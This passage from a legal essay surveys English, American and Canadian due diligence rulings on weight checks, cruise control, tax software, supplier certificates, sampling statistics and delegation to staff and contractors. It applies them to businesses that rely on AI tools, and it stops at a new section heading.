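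Inspectors test this on samples. When they check at the end of a packing line, the batch is the line's maximum hourly output. If that is more than 3,200 bags, inspectors using one version of the test take 125 of them and reject the batch if eight or more are defective. Eight in 125 is 6.4%, well above 2.5%, so an acceptable batch rarely fails by bad luck. However, a batch with 5% defective bags would still pass about seven times in ten. The check on the average includes a similar allowance. For a sample of 50, the average can be up to 0.379 standard deviations (a measure of how much the bags vary) below the labelled weight.

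The third requirement makes no allowance for chance. During Hattersley's speech, the MP Gwilym Roberts pointed out that ordinary variation would put about one package in 10,000 below the absolute limit, and asked how a manufacturer could prevent this. Hattersley conceded that sometimes a manufacturer could not, and trusted courts and inspectors to be reasonable. The actual proportion depends on the machine. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on the label, and 2.5% of bags are short by more than the tolerance, roughly one bag in 23,000 will be short by more than twice the tolerance. At 20 million bags a week, that is nearly 900 bags. The 2006 Regulations keep the due diligence defence, which a careful packer needs for bags like these.

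The Regulations also turned something like Golden Wonder's random checks into a legal duty. A packer must either measure every package or run sampling checks rigorous enough to ensure that the packages comply. If it samples, it must record the checks and any resulting corrections, and keep the records until the date by which customers should consume the product or for a year, whichever comes first. Failing to do so is itself an offence. The official *Guide to packaging regulations 2006 version 3D* lets the packer choose the checking procedure, so a factory can use AI to spot a drifting filling machine, as long as the equipment is suitable and the factory keeps the records.

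These rules cover only quantity, so 2.5% is not an error rate the law accepts from machines in general. The rules do not help a factory whose scanner misses 2.5% of the packets containing glass.

### Drivers who blamed their cruise control

In *State v. Baker* (1977), the Court of Appeals of Kansas upheld Keith Baker's conviction for driving at 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. At trial, Baker wanted to show that his cruise control had stuck in the "accelerate" position, that he had hit the off and coast buttons and tapped the brakes without immediate success, and that he later had the device repaired. The trial judge excluded this evidence, convicted him, and fined him $10 and costs.

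Baker conceded that speeding was an absolute liability offence, for which good intentions and care are no defence, so he argued that he had not acted voluntarily. The court agreed that a driver would have a defence if the speeding resulted from an unforeseen event that he did not cause and could not prevent. Courts elsewhere had acquitted a driver whose brakes failed without warning and another whose throttle spring broke. But the Kansas court considered cruise control different because brakes and throttles are essential to driving a car, whereas a driver chooses to switch on cruise control and has therefore "voluntarily delegated partial control". In the court's view, he cannot escape his duty to obey the speed limit by giving a mechanical device a task he would normally perform himself.

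Much of this reasoning came from *State v. Packin* (1969), a decision of the Superior Court of New Jersey. Milton Packin had his cruise control repaired, set it to 50 mph and did not look at the speedometer again. The car "took off", and radar recorded it at 69 mph. The court held that he was still "driving" the car, and that he only had to touch the brake to disengage the cruise control.

The distinction between essential and optional equipment fits Packin better than Baker. If Baker's account was true, he was in much the same position as a driver with a stuck throttle once he had tapped the brakes and the car kept accelerating. The court answered that he alone had activated the device and had apparently managed to stop when the police told him to. Courts also disagreed about failures of essential parts. The *Baker* opinion describes a case in which the Ohio Supreme Court restored the conviction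 of a bus driver who ran a stop sign after his brakes failed, even though he had no warning and was not responsible for maintaining them.

Under *Baker*, a machine's act counts as its user's act. If a treatment plant's software opens a valve and releases polluted water, the plant has released it and cannot answer that the software did it. This establishes only the prohibited act. *Baker* does not decide whether a careful business should be convicted, because care was no defence to the charge. The result differs from *Golden Wonder* for the same reason. Fookes's proposal would have put crisp manufacturers in much the same position as Baker.

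If the two drivers could have used a due diligence defence, the Kansas court would have had to hear Baker's evidence. It might have asked whether the device had given trouble before and how quickly he reacted. Packin would probably have lost anyway, because he trusted a device that had just been repaired without looking at the instrument that would have shown whether it worked. A business that installs an AI update and checks none of the results takes a similar risk.

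Voluntary delegation could also matter when a court considers whether a precaution was reasonable. Golden Wonder had no practical way to weigh each bag by hand, but a shop that replaces a competent cashier with age-estimation software gives up an alternative that worked and would have to explain why. It would have a good answer if the software missed fewer under-age buyers than the cashier did, but it would need figures for both.

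### Dealers Auto Auction and the missing tax forms

The most relevant decision on software is *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner*, which the US Tax Court issued in April 2025. It concerned tax penalties, not a criminal offence, and the company had to show "reasonable cause" instead of all reasonable precautions. In its case, that meant proving that the failure arose from events beyond its control and that it had acted responsibly before and after. The test is close enough to due diligence to be instructive, since the company had the burden of proof and the court examined what it had done to make sure its software worked.

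*LLC lacks reasonable cause for information-reporting failures*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes a company that runs a car auction in Phoenix. American businesses that receive more than $10,000 in cash for a sale must report it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 8300 and send the customer a statement. For 2014, the IRS penalised the company $21,200 for 121 missing forms and 91 missing statements. The company then bought a program, AuctionMaster. According to its instructions, the program would track cash payments and print the forms on request. The instructions did not mention filing the forms. According to the promotional material, the IRS had approved the software.

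In 2016 the company filed 116 forms. The IRS found that it should have filed at least 266 more, so it had filed at most 30% of the required forms. The IRS imposed penalties of $118,140. The company blamed the software for not alerting it to the missing forms.

The Tax Court rejected the IRS's argument that relying on software could never be reasonable cause, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner*, a commentary written with help from the AI tool NotebookLM. The IRS had cited *United States v. Boyle*, a 1985 Supreme Court ruling that a taxpayer who leaves filing to an agent cannot blame the agent for missing the deadline. The Tax Court thought this case was different because the company claimed that the software had failed to tell it a form was due, not that it had handed over the job of filing. Under the IRS's own manual, major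 hardware or software problems can be beyond a filer's control, so a malfunction could excuse a company that had used the software correctly.

Dealers Auto lost because it could not prove that this had happened. Its brief said only that there "may have been a failure with the computer system". The company did not make clear whether this supposed fault had stopped the program from producing forms or had kept finished forms from reaching the IRS. The vendor had released an update in June 2017, but its messages described improved features, not the repair of a fault. Suppliers of AI tools also tend to announce updates as improvements, so a customer who wants to blame an earlier version will need better evidence than the release notes.

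The company had also failed to show that it acted responsibly. The accountant Steve Hamilton quotes the court as saying that the record gave "no insight" into the company's installation, training or use of the software, though the company did not have to prove every data entry correct. The court also saw a warning sign in the number of forms the company produced, which fell from at least 212 in 2014 to 116 in 2016. The company could not explain why the fall had seemed reasonable. It had assumed that the software worked because it was "generating some information returns".

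The figure of 212 may count omissions instead of forms filed, since it is exactly the sum of the 121 missing forms and 91 missing statements that led to the 2014 penalties. Some of those omissions did not involve Forms 8300 sent to the IRS, so the comparison with 116 may be rougher than it looks. But the court's point does not depend on the exact number, because a company that had already been penalized for missing dozens of forms had good reason to compare the program's output with its cash records, and there was no evidence that it had done so.

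Hamilton thinks the result was harsh because the company had tried to comply by buying software and filing some forms, yet the IRS treated it like a business that had never intended to comply. He has a point about the size of the penalty, but his argument is weaker as a criticism of the court's finding on responsibility. Buying a tool is evidence of a precaution, but without some evidence of how staff used it, the court could not infer that anyone had checked whether it worked.

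### How far these rulings reach for AI tools

None of the rulings above is a direct precedent, because no defendant in them pleaded reliance on an AI tool as due diligence or a reasonable excuse. The cases in which courts have penalised lawyers for filing citations invented by a language model are not direct precedents either, because they concern a lawyer's duties to the court. Regulators' warnings, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's letter to the company Purolea, are not rulings. In May 2025 the law firm Gray Reed applied *Dealers Auto* to AI tax software and concluded that taxpayers would need evidence of proper operation and oversight. It left open whether a taxpayer could rely on an accountant who had used AI.

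*Golden Wonder* is most useful to a business whose tool makes steady errors that are easy to measure. A filling machine's errors vary around a target, and anyone with scales can find them, so this week's checks are a fair guide to next week's bags. An image classifier may handle thousands of packets well and then fail on every packet with a new design. Random checks also reveal less about a classifier. Suppose one packet in 10,000 contains glass and the classifier misses a tenth of those. About one in 100,000 of the packets it passes will then contain glass, and someone who opens 1,000 of them has only a 1% chance of finding any. The factory could copy Golden Wonder's system and learn almost nothing about this risk. It would learn far more by testing the classifier on packets known to be faulty.

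Golden Wonder's argument that it had the best machines available is also harder to make with AI, because the best tool may change within months. The ruling does not require a business to buy each new model. But Golden Wonder's defence relied on continuing checks as well as good equipment, and a vendor's update to an AI tool can change the results on every production line at once.

*Dealers Auto* raises a different difficulty, because the question there is whether the software malfunctioned. A classifier that misses faulty packets no more often than its vendor disclosed has not malfunctioned. The business would have to argue, as Golden Wonder did, that accepting the known error rate was reasonable. That argument is much easier to make when a packet is two grams short of crisps than when a label omits peanuts and the customer is allergic to them.

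A business is also unlikely to succeed by arguing that an AI error was unforeseeable, the kind of event for which *Baker* left room. Anyone who has read the vendor's accuracy figures knows that a classifier will mislabel some photographs, though it may be impossible to predict which ones. If the tool is a language model, it may give a different answer to the same question the next time, so the business may be unable to reproduce the error after an accident. Unless the business kept the original input and output and a note of the version in use, it could say only that there may have been a failure, like Dealers Auto.

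## Rulings on supplier assurances, certificates and samples

A shop that sells painted toys cannot tell by looking whether the paint contains too much lead, so it relies on its supplier's word, a certificate, or tests on a few toys. English courts have often decided whether this reliance amounts to due diligence, and in the best-known cases most defendants lost. A business that trusts an AI vendor's accuracy figure is in a similar position, because it also depends on someone else's claim about something it cannot see.

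### Assurances, contract terms and silence

The wholesalers in *Riley v Webb* (1987) supplied "secretary sets" that broke the safety rules for pencils and similar goods. Their order forms required all goods to meet any relevant statutory requirements, and they had dealt with the supplier for 15 years. They argued that a small staff handling many product lines could not reasonably test goods at random. According to Oxfordshire County Council's digest of cases, the High Court rejected the defence because the wholesalers could have asked the supplier for a specific statement about these goods or named the regulations in the contract.

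Boots had already taken the second of those steps in *Garrett v Boots* (1980), but it still lost. It had told its suppliers about the same pencil regulations and made compliance a condition of the contract, yet some pencils contained too much heavy metal. The court accepted that a village shop might not have to do more, but said a retailer of Boots's size could have tested random samples. It acknowledged that sampling might not have found the faulty pencils, but did not treat that as an excuse. A business that never tested its AI tool would therefore gain little by arguing that the tool would probably have passed.

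The two rulings are consistent if the court in *Riley* was only naming the cheapest step the wholesalers had missed. Nothing in the digest suggests that a better-worded contract alone would have been enough.

In *Taylor v Lawrence Fraser* (1977), toy wholesalers had a written undertaking from the manufacturers that the toys complied with the regulations. They had also given local trading standards officers an open invitation to visit and take samples. When the paint turned out to contain too much lead, the court held that the wholesalers could have had it analysed themselves and could not delegate their responsibility to the officers.

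*Kenworthy*, the 2007 toy agent case, shows that the missing step may take little effort. Scott Kenworthy was the sole UK agent for a German company, Handelshaus, which guaranteed in its contract with him that its toys met the safety rules. A painted hammer bench sold through him contained too much lead and chromium, although it carried a European conformity mark. Kenworthy could have had the company's technical files for free, but he asked for information only when a customer or trading standards wanted it. If he had asked about the bench, he might have learned that nobody had tested it or the batch of 900 it came from.

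The magistrates convicted him because he could have checked the guarantee at no cost. The High Court of Justice quashed the conviction on a different point without reviewing that finding, so the finding is not a precedent. It is still a fair guide to how a local court may react to a buyer who never asked for the paperwork.

Raysun, a large importer, sent its Hong Kong manufacturer details of the UK requirements for crayons and asked to be told only about adverse test reports. It received none. Each year it imported a single batch of 7,000 to 10,000 dozen packets and had one packet analysed, which passed. The crayons, labelled "poisonless", broke the pencil regulations, and Raysun's defence failed on appeal in 1988. The court pointed out that the reporting arrangement did not show that anyone had carried out tests. Raysun would also have received no reports if the factory had stopped testing.

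Some monitoring software works in the same way and sends a message only when it finds a problem. A week without messages could then mean that the products were clean or that somebody had unplugged the camera. The manager could tell which from a daily count of the items checked.

### Tests and questions that would have cost little

Under the *Trade Descriptions Act 1968*, a business accused of describing goods falsely could plead "reliance on information supplied to him", but only if it had also taken all reasonable precautions. In *Sherratt v Gerald's* (1970), a jeweller had relied on a wholesaler's reputation and experience when it sold a "waterproof" watch that filled with water after an hour in a bowl. The defence failed because the jeweller could have tested a watch in a glass of water.

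A year later, in *Sutton v Perry Sanger*, dog dealers had sold a cross-breed as a Sheltie. They had the supplier's description and an unsigned pedigree document. They had also visited a vet, who didn't tell them that the dog wasn't a Sheltie, but nobody had asked the vet about the breed. The court held that the dealers needed to take greater precautions because they were not breeders or experts in Shelties.

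The vet's visit is the most instructive part of the case for anyone buying AI, because a competent, independent person had examined the actual dog and the dealers still had no evidence of its breed. Similarly, a camera system that checks every packet for torn seals provides no evidence that the allergen labels are correct.

### Why meeting a standard may not meet the law

The toy tricycle in *Balding v Lew Ways* (1995) had a protrusion that could have injured a child. The company relied on a test report showing that the tricycle met the relevant British and European standard. According to Oxfordshire's digest, the defence failed because the company had not asked whether the tricycle met the "essential safety requirements" in the toy regulations. The court refused to assume that a product that meets a published standard also complies with the law.

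A standard sets particular tests, while a general safety requirement covers dangers even if no test exists for them. A toy can therefore pass every test and still have a dangerous part. Product safety law often presumes that goods meeting an officially recognised standard are lawful, but only for the hazards the standard covers. Under the toy regulations of the period, an approved body could also certify that a model met the essential requirements themselves. The company had failed to ask whether its toy met those requirements.

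A business's internal procedures may also fail to cover what the law requires. Nottingham City Council's *Ensuring compliance with Trading Standards law* (2011) warns that a quality management system provides no defence if it does not refer to legal requirements, even if it is certified to ISO 9000. An auditor might correctly certify that a factory follows its own procedures even though none of them deals with lead.

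Failing a standard does not always mean breaking the law. Kenworthy's conviction was overturned because the magistrates had evidence that the metals in the toy exceeded the limits, but none about what those amounts would do to a child. A seller who was neither the toy's manufacturer nor its importer committed the offence only if the toy would jeopardise someone's safety in foreseeable use. Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, describes a civil claim over a child-resistant bottle cap that took less force to open than the British Standard required. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the public was entitled to expect a product to perform as official safety standards require.

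Bromley Council tells shops that they can use a test report from the manufacturer, another party or an accredited laboratory, but that accreditation gives a "far higher degree of confidence". An accredited laboratory is more likely to have done the test properly, but the shop still has to ask for the right test.

A certificate may also cover only one stage of a process. This was the problem in the High Court case *Secretary of State for Health and Social Care v PPE Medpro Limited* (2025), a dispute over 25 million surgical gowns the government bought during the pandemic for almost £122 million. It was a contract claim with no due diligence defence, so it applies here only by analogy, but the judgment examines the certificates in unusual detail.

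The contract required the gowns to be sterilised so that no more than one in a million would be non-sterile. The factories had them irradiated. The international standard for this, ISO 11137, requires measuring how many microbes the gowns carry before treatment, using the result to set the radiation dose, and testing that dose on samples. The irradiation company then has to show that its equipment delivers the dose reliably. Medpro had a certificate for Part 1 of the standard and records of the doses delivered, but no evidence that anyone had set the dose by a proper method. One irradiation company stated in its report that the customer would specify the dose.

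Mrs Justice Cockerill accepted that, leaving aside the contract's other terms, a seller could prove compliance with separate documents for each stage. But certifying one stage was not enough if nobody had certified the others. Medpro's expert said no company he had dealt with would have skipped the dose-setting work. The judge replied that "inference is not validation", and thought the inference unsafe anyway because there was evidence that the customer had chosen the dose.

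The expert had also tried to estimate the number of microbes by assuming that the dose was correct and working backwards. He supported this estimate with laboratory figures that he had misread by a factor of 100. On the corrected figures, the gowns needed about 28 kilograys of radiation, but where there were records, the factories had specified only 18.2 to 20.3 kilograys. The absence of the document may therefore have concealed a real failure in the process.

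The gowns' CE conformity marks had a similar gap. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' press summary, *Department of Health and Social Care v PPE Medpro Limited* (2025), they lacked the number of an outside approval body, which the law required for sterile products. Anyone who checked only for the letters "CE" would have missed the problem.

### How much a sample proves

*P M Supplies v Devon* (1991) concerned imported toys whose eyes could come off. The importer's director had visited the Chinese factory to look at its methods, and the company had arranged some testing in-house and by the public analyst (a scientist who tests products for local authorities). It had inspected 114 toys and tested 18 from a batch of 80,000. The court held that the company had to prove this sampling was statistically adequate and had failed to do so.

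Suppose a share *p* of the batch is faulty and the company picks *n* toys at random. Each toy has a 1 − *p* chance of being sound, so the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 2% of the batch, or 1,600 toys, were faulty, the company would find none of them about 70% of the time with 18 tests and about 10% of the time with 114 inspections.

The same formula gives the highest fault rate reasonably consistent with a clean sample. By convention, statisticians set the chance of a clean sample at 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), known as the 95% upper bound. If the true fault rate were higher, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time.

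| Random items tested, with no faults found | 95% upper bound on the fault rate | Faulty toys this would mean in a batch of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 76,000 |
| 18 | 15.3% | about 12,300 |
| 114 | 2.6% | about 2,100 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 800 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 80 |

For samples of more than about 30, dividing 3 by the number tested gives nearly the same answer. The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the fault rate, which could be zero. Oxfordshire's digest does not give the importer's test results, so the figures for 18 and 114 assume the best case for the company, that every toy passed.

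Batch size hardly affects the calculation. Testing 18 toys from a batch of 800 would give almost the same bound as testing 18 from 80,000, so the test's statistical weakness did not come from the tiny fraction sampled. A court can still reasonably expect more tests on a larger batch, because more children are at risk and the cost of testing is spread over more toys.

The main assumption behind the calculation is that the company chose the toys at random from the whole batch. If the factory picks the samples, it can pick good ones, making the batch look safer than it is. Samples chosen because they look suspicious can make it look worse. The UK government's *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme* warns against using its results to estimate national compliance, because local authorities typically choose products that have raised safety concerns. Testing the most suspicious items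 is still often a sensible use of money for a business trying to find faults.

The formula also assumes that the test always detects the fault. If an inspector notices only half of the loose eyes, the bound for 114 toys doubles to 5.2%.

Faults are harder to detect by sampling when they occur together. Handelshaus's owner blamed a defective batch of paint for the problem with the hammer bench. If a factory used bad paint only at the end of a production run, testing toys from the first cartons would not reveal it, however many were tested. But if all of Raysun's crayons had come from one well-mixed vat, a single packet would have been good evidence about the whole batch, and the 95% in the table would be far too pessimistic. Raysun would have had to show that the crayons came from such a vat.

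The 95% figure is a statistical convention, not a legal rule. The accused has to prove on the balance of probabilities that it took all reasonable precautions, but that standard doesn't set how sure it had to be about the toys. A reasonable importer would want to be more than 50% sure about toys with eyes that a child could swallow. A company might still argue for a 50% bound, which would be 3.8% for 18 toys and 0.6% for 114, but it would be applying the standard of proof to the wrong question.

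Nottingham City Council suggests choosing a sample size based on how serious a failure would be, the cost of testing, the size of the business and earlier results, among other factors. This is more realistic than requiring the same level of confidence for every product. A series of batches that passed testing is useful evidence if the factory and its materials have not changed.

Testing finished goods may be impractical when faults are very rare. In *Medpro*, the judge thought a fairly small sample could verify a limit of one non-sterile gown in ten, and by the formula 29 sterile gowns would be enough. A limit of one in a million would require nearly 3 million sterile gowns, and opening the packages would ruin the gowns. The seller therefore had to prove that its process was sound.

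It takes far less testing to show that a batch is bad than to show that it is good. *DHSC wins £122m case against peer-backed PPE firm* (Dunton, 2025) reports evidence in court suggesting that 103 of 140 gowns had failed. Even a sample that small would be damning if the gowns were representative and nobody had contaminated them after delivery. The judge decided the case on the missing process evidence and did not need to rely on these tests.

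### When reliance succeeded

Some defendants have successfully relied on outside information or standards. In *Lewin v Rothersthorpe Road Garage* (1984), a salesman falsely described a used car's mileage. The garage had adopted a recognised code of practice, drawn up in consultation with the Office of Fair Trading, a government consumer body. It had trained its salesmen in the code and held regular meetings to reinforce it. The court accepted the defence. The code helped because it dealt with the relevant risk and the garage had put it into practice.

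*Naish v Gore* (1971) also concerned a second-hand car. Lord Widgery, the Lord Chief Justice, observed that the dealer had taken some trouble to satisfy himself about the car. He refused to lay down a general rule that dealers must wait for the log book and check with the previous owner, though he thought those steps might be wise in some cases. He contrasted the dealer's efforts with cases like that of the watch, where the seller had taken no precautions.

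*Naish* gives defendants only limited support, because the High Court decided only that the magistrates were entitled to acquit the dealer. Another court might have convicted on similar facts without making a legal error. LCCSA's *Enfield London Borough Council v Argos Ltd* (2008) records a similar result for a store that had sold a knife to a child. The High Court will not uphold an acquittal that no reasonable court could have reached, as in *Pinch a Pound*.

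Lawyers also cite two cases in which defendants successfully relied on official checks, *Hurley v Martinez* on wine testing and *Carrick v Taunton Vale Meat Traders* on meat inspection. Detailed accounts of their facts are scarce, so they are a weak basis for a general rule.

The checker's independence does not explain the split well. The dealers in *Perry Sanger* lost even though the vet was independent. Section 21 of the Food Safety Act allows a shop to rely on its supplier's checks if that is reasonable, even though a supplier is not independent of its own goods. An outsider has less reason to hide a fault, but still has to look for it to be able to report it.

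Official status carries more weight, as long as an official has examined the goods. Official meat inspection meets that condition, unlike the open invitation in *Taylor*. Approval of documents carries less weight. Before the *Medpro* contract, a civil servant wrote that the gowns had been "approved by Technical", the department's technical team. The High Court thought this implied at most that the gowns seemed capable of meeting the requirements.

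Even an official examination covers only what officials can find at that stage. The Food Standards Agency describes a bull that passed an official vet's checks before slaughter in 2014. An inspector then found three abscesses in the carcase, and the official vet declared the meat unfit. The company's vet disagreed, and the dispute lasted seven years. The case shows why a business needs to know which official check it is relying on, although it was not about due diligence.

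A lack of means helps a defendant only up to a point. The court in *Boots* would have asked less of a village shop, and Golden Wonder did not have to weigh every bag. But a small staff did not excuse the wholesalers in *Riley* from asking for a specific statement, and a lack of expertise counted against the dog dealers.

Most of the rulings make sense if the court asked whether someone competent had looked for the relevant fault and whether the accused had left an affordable step undone. Boots had no test results, and the tricycle company had results for the wrong requirement. The garage in *Lewin* had a suitable system and used it. This interpretation is based on about a dozen cases, many of them read only in summaries of a few lines, so a court could depart from it without contradicting any of them.

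### AI vendors' claims, benchmark scores and certificates

An AI vendor's promise that its tool is "99.9% accurate" has the same weakness as the general condition in *Riley*. It leaves out which faults the vendor tested for and how many faulty items it used. If one packet in 1,000 has the wrong label, a tool that passes every packet is 99.9% accurate but catches none of the wrong labels. The buyer needs the tool's miss rate for the fault that would make its product unlawful.

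After *Kenworthy*, a buyer would also take a risk by not asking for the vendor's test report, especially if the report is free. If the vendor refuses to supply one, the buyer has a reason to be cautious and should do more testing of its own.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items used to compare tools, and a good score on one resembles the report in *Balding*. A tool might score well on a public set of food photographs that contains no labels in Welsh, or that treats every missing ingredient as equally serious, when the law may be concerned with one allergen on one product. A benchmark can also make a tool look better than it is if the tool was trained on the same photographs, much as a factory can make its goods look better by choosing the samples.

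A certificate that the vendor meets ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, would raise the problem that Nottingham's guidance describes. It could show that the vendor has procedures for managing AI risks, but not how often the tool misses peanuts on a customer's production line. The certificate may be a good reason to choose one vendor over another, but it does not replace testing the tool.

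*Medpro* suggests a further risk when the customer configures the tool. The irradiation company took its dose from the customer, and nobody could show that the dose was right. Similarly, a vendor may test its model carefully while the customer sets the threshold for rejecting packets. If each assumes that the other has tested this setting, both have relied on an inference.

A challenge test could fill the gap, and the sampling formula applies to it directly, with *p* as the miss rate. If the tool catches 18 of 18 faulty packets, its miss rate could still be about 15%. Confirming a vendor's claimed miss rate of 0.5% at the same level of confidence would take 598 faulty packets with no misses. A small bakery could hardly be expected to do that, but it could try ten, which is the nearest equivalent of the glass of water. If the tool misses 30% of faulty labels, a test of ten packets has a 97%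 chance of exposing the problem.

The comparison with pencils and toys has limits, some of which make the AI buyer's position harder. A laboratory report on a batch of crayons describes goods that already exist and will not change on the shelf. An AI vendor's report describes how the tool handled the vendor's test items, but the buyer's lighting or packaging may differ, and an update may change the tool after the tests. Even an honest and independent report is therefore less direct evidence of how the tool will handle tomorrow's packets than a laboratory report is of the condition of the crayons.

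AI errors may also cluster more than faults in manufactured goods, since a classifier can fail on every packet of one design. The bound then holds only if the mix of faults is similar to the one in the test. A buyer would learn more from a smaller test set that covered its own packet designs and the most dangerous mistakes than from hundreds of nearly identical packets.

In other respects, an AI tool is easier to test than physical goods. Opening a sterile gown ruins it, and laboratory analysis of paint costs money each time. A business can keep a set of faulty packets and put them through an AI tool after every update without damaging them, often at little cost beyond staff time. Boots lost because it had not done some affordable sampling, and a business that could have tested its AI tool on a box of faulty packets in an afternoon would find it harder still to explain why it had not.

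## Rulings on delegating checks to staff, contractors and experts

A large business has to leave most of its checks to employees and contractors, and some to outside experts. Courts have long accepted this, provided that the business chose these people sensibly and monitored their work. The rulings help in judging reliance on AI because they show which qualities the courts relied on in human delegates.

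### Tesco's washing powder

In September 1969 a poster in the window of a Tesco store in Northwich offered giant packets of Radiant washing powder for 2s. 11d. instead of the usual 3s. 11d. A pensioner, Thomas Coane, found only packets marked with the usual price. The cashier charged him that price, and he complained to a weights and measures inspector. Under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968, it was an offence to indicate a price lower than the real one.

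The House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971) describes how the special packets ran out one evening and an assistant refilled the shelf with ordinary ones without telling the manager, Mr Clement. Mr Clement thought he still had four full cases of the special packets, but the cases were empty. His duties included checking the special offers and recording the result in a book. The next morning's entry read "All special offers O.K.", although he had not looked at the soap shelf. The entries for earlier days that week were written after the inspector's complaint.

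Tesco argued that the offence was due to the act or default of "another person", Clement, and that it had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. It had sent him on a six-day management course and a half-day course on the Act, and had given him a manual and regular price lists. A branch inspector, who supervised only six to eight stores, visited every week. An area controller, a regional director and the board ranked above the inspector.

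The magistrates thought this system was good enough but convicted Tesco because they thought a company's own manager could not be "another person". An appeal court disagreed on that point but upheld the conviction because, in its view, Tesco was answerable for carelessness by anyone it had asked to supervise. The House of Lords rejected both arguments and allowed Tesco's appeal.

On the first point, the Lords held that "another person" means anyone except those who act as the company itself, such as its directors. A board can add someone to those who act as the company by giving them full discretion over part of its management. Clement had no such discretion and took orders from several levels above him, so he counted as "another person".

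The second point matters more for AI. Lord Diplock reasoned that appointing a supervisor may be a reasonable way for an employer "to perform" its duty of diligence, so the employer is not handing that duty over. If any supervisor's carelessness defeated the defence, it would be almost worthless. The company must still select and train its supervisors with care, set up an effective system of supervision and use diligence to see that people follow it. Lord Reid warned magistrates not to accept a "paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it".

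The ruling is weak support for a business whose only evidence of a check is a set of ticked boxes, because the Lords took the magistrates' findings on supervision as given. The book of checks itself seems rather like a scheme that existed only on paper, since some entries were written up late even though the branch inspector and area controller were supposed to inspect it.

Some politicians thought the ruling let large companies off too easily. According to Hansard (1971), the MP Fletcher-Cooke complained that nobody had expected a large concern to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers". The minister, Mr Ridley, replied that the company also had to prove that it had taken care itself. Lord Reid had already answered the related complaint that the defence favoured large employers over small shopkeepers. He said that Clement was the shopkeeper's counterpart and could have been prosecuted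 himself.

### Naming the person at fault

In *Westminster City Council v Turner Gow* (1984), a driver delivered less coal than he should have, and a court convicted him separately. According to Nottingham City Council's summary, the company's own defence succeeded because it had given every driver written instructions, displayed copies in the weighbridge office and run checks at the weighbridge. The driver knew his instructions and deliberately disobeyed them.

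A business that blames an employee must identify that employee. LCCSA's *Kilhey Court Hotels Ltd v Wigan Metropolitan Borough Council* (2004), a short note on a High Court ruling, concerns a hotel that failed to do so. According to a summary published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the hotel was convicted of ten food safety offences over mouldy food and a dirty kitchen. It did not dispute the state of the kitchen, but argued that it had a comprehensive food safety system and had carefully chosen and trained its staff, and that two employees had let it down.

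The lower court rejected the defence because a misunderstanding by the hotel's lawyer had left one of the two out of the notice to the prosecution. The High Court accepted that the hotel had been diligent and would have been acquitted if the notice had been complete. It used its powers to correct the omission and quashed the convictions. In *Kilhey Court*, then, a good system did protect a business from the consequences of bad practice in its kitchen.

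The ruling also means that a business cannot always avoid naming someone by relying on the general defence in section 21(1) of the Food Safety Act. If a factory argues only that its AI tool missed a faulty packet, it has no person to name. But if the evidence shows that a shift leader switched off the alerts, the factory may lose the defence unless its notice names the shift leader, so it needs to know who was responsible for the tool that day.

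Lord Diplock made a similar point in *Tesco*. He thought a company had a defective system for allocating duties if it could not identify the person whose act or default caused an offence. He was thinking of staff, but the same criticism would apply to a business where nobody knows who approved an AI tool's settings.

### Hiring a contractor in Sudbury

In 2015 the City of Greater Sudbury, in Ontario, hired Interpaving to repair a water main. An Interpaving employee reversed a road grader through an intersection and killed a pedestrian. Safety regulations required a fence between the work and the public, and signallers to direct traffic, but neither was in place. Interpaving pleaded guilty. The province also prosecuted the city, whose only employees at the site were inspectors who occasionally checked the quality of the work.

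The Supreme Court of Canada split four to four in *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)* (2023), which left in place a lower court's ruling that the city was an employer and had broken its duty. Justice Martin, writing for the four judges who agreed with that result, relied on the wording of Ontario's Act, which defines an employer as someone who employs workers or contracts for their services and does not mention control. Because the city had employed the inspectors and contracted with Interpaving, it committed the offence when the fence and signallers were missing, even though Interpaving was running the site.

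In her view, control matters only when the accused tries to prove due diligence. The Act gives several businesses the same duty so that one may catch what another misses, an approach known as "belt and braces". If prosecutors had to prove control first, each business could point to another that had more.

Three of the dissenting judges would have held the city responsible only for safety measures connected to work it controlled. They thought the alternative made every employer on a site "responsible for everything that anyone does", and that a business without control could not make anyone safer. The disagreement matters in practice because the prosecution must prove the offence and the accused must prove the defence. Under Justice Martin's approach, an employer that hands a safety check to a software vendor must prove that doing so was reasonable.

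She listed four matters, among others, that a court might consider:

- how much control the accused had over the workplace or its workers
- whether it gave control to the contractor to make up for its own lack of skill or knowledge
- whether it assessed the contractor's ability to follow the rules before hiring it
- whether it effectively monitored the contractor's work.

The case then returned to the Ontario Superior Court, which in 2024 upheld the trial judge's finding that the city had been diligent. *Ontario, Canada Court Affirms City Lacked Control of Workplace*, by the employment lawyers Levy, Jakibchuk and Barbalat, describes the evidence. The city lacked the expertise to do the work safely and had paid a premium for a contractor that had it. It had used Interpaving on 40 projects in the previous five years and required the contractor's employees to take safety training. During the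 work it told Interpaving about traffic problems, passed on public complaints, raised concerns about signs and fencing, and attended progress meetings.

That last group of facts could have counted against the city. If the city knew people were worried about the fencing, a prosecutor could ask why it did not insist on a fence. The trial judge treated the warnings as evidence of monitoring, and the Superior Court could not replace her view with its own unless she had made a clear error. Another judge might have reached the opposite conclusion.

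Two decisions of a British Columbia tribunal suggest when relying on a contractor counts as taking all reasonable precautions. OHS Insider's *2025 Due Diligence Cases Scorecard*, an annual review for Canadian safety managers, describes a city that overturned a penalty of $514,991 for traffic control violations. The city knew less about traffic control than the specialist company it had hired, and had given that company the information it needed. In the other case, a contractor in charge of an oil and gas site relied on a subcontractor's programme for controlling exposure to lead. The contractor lost because it had "clear notice" that lead was probably present and needed testing.

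### Reading the expert's report

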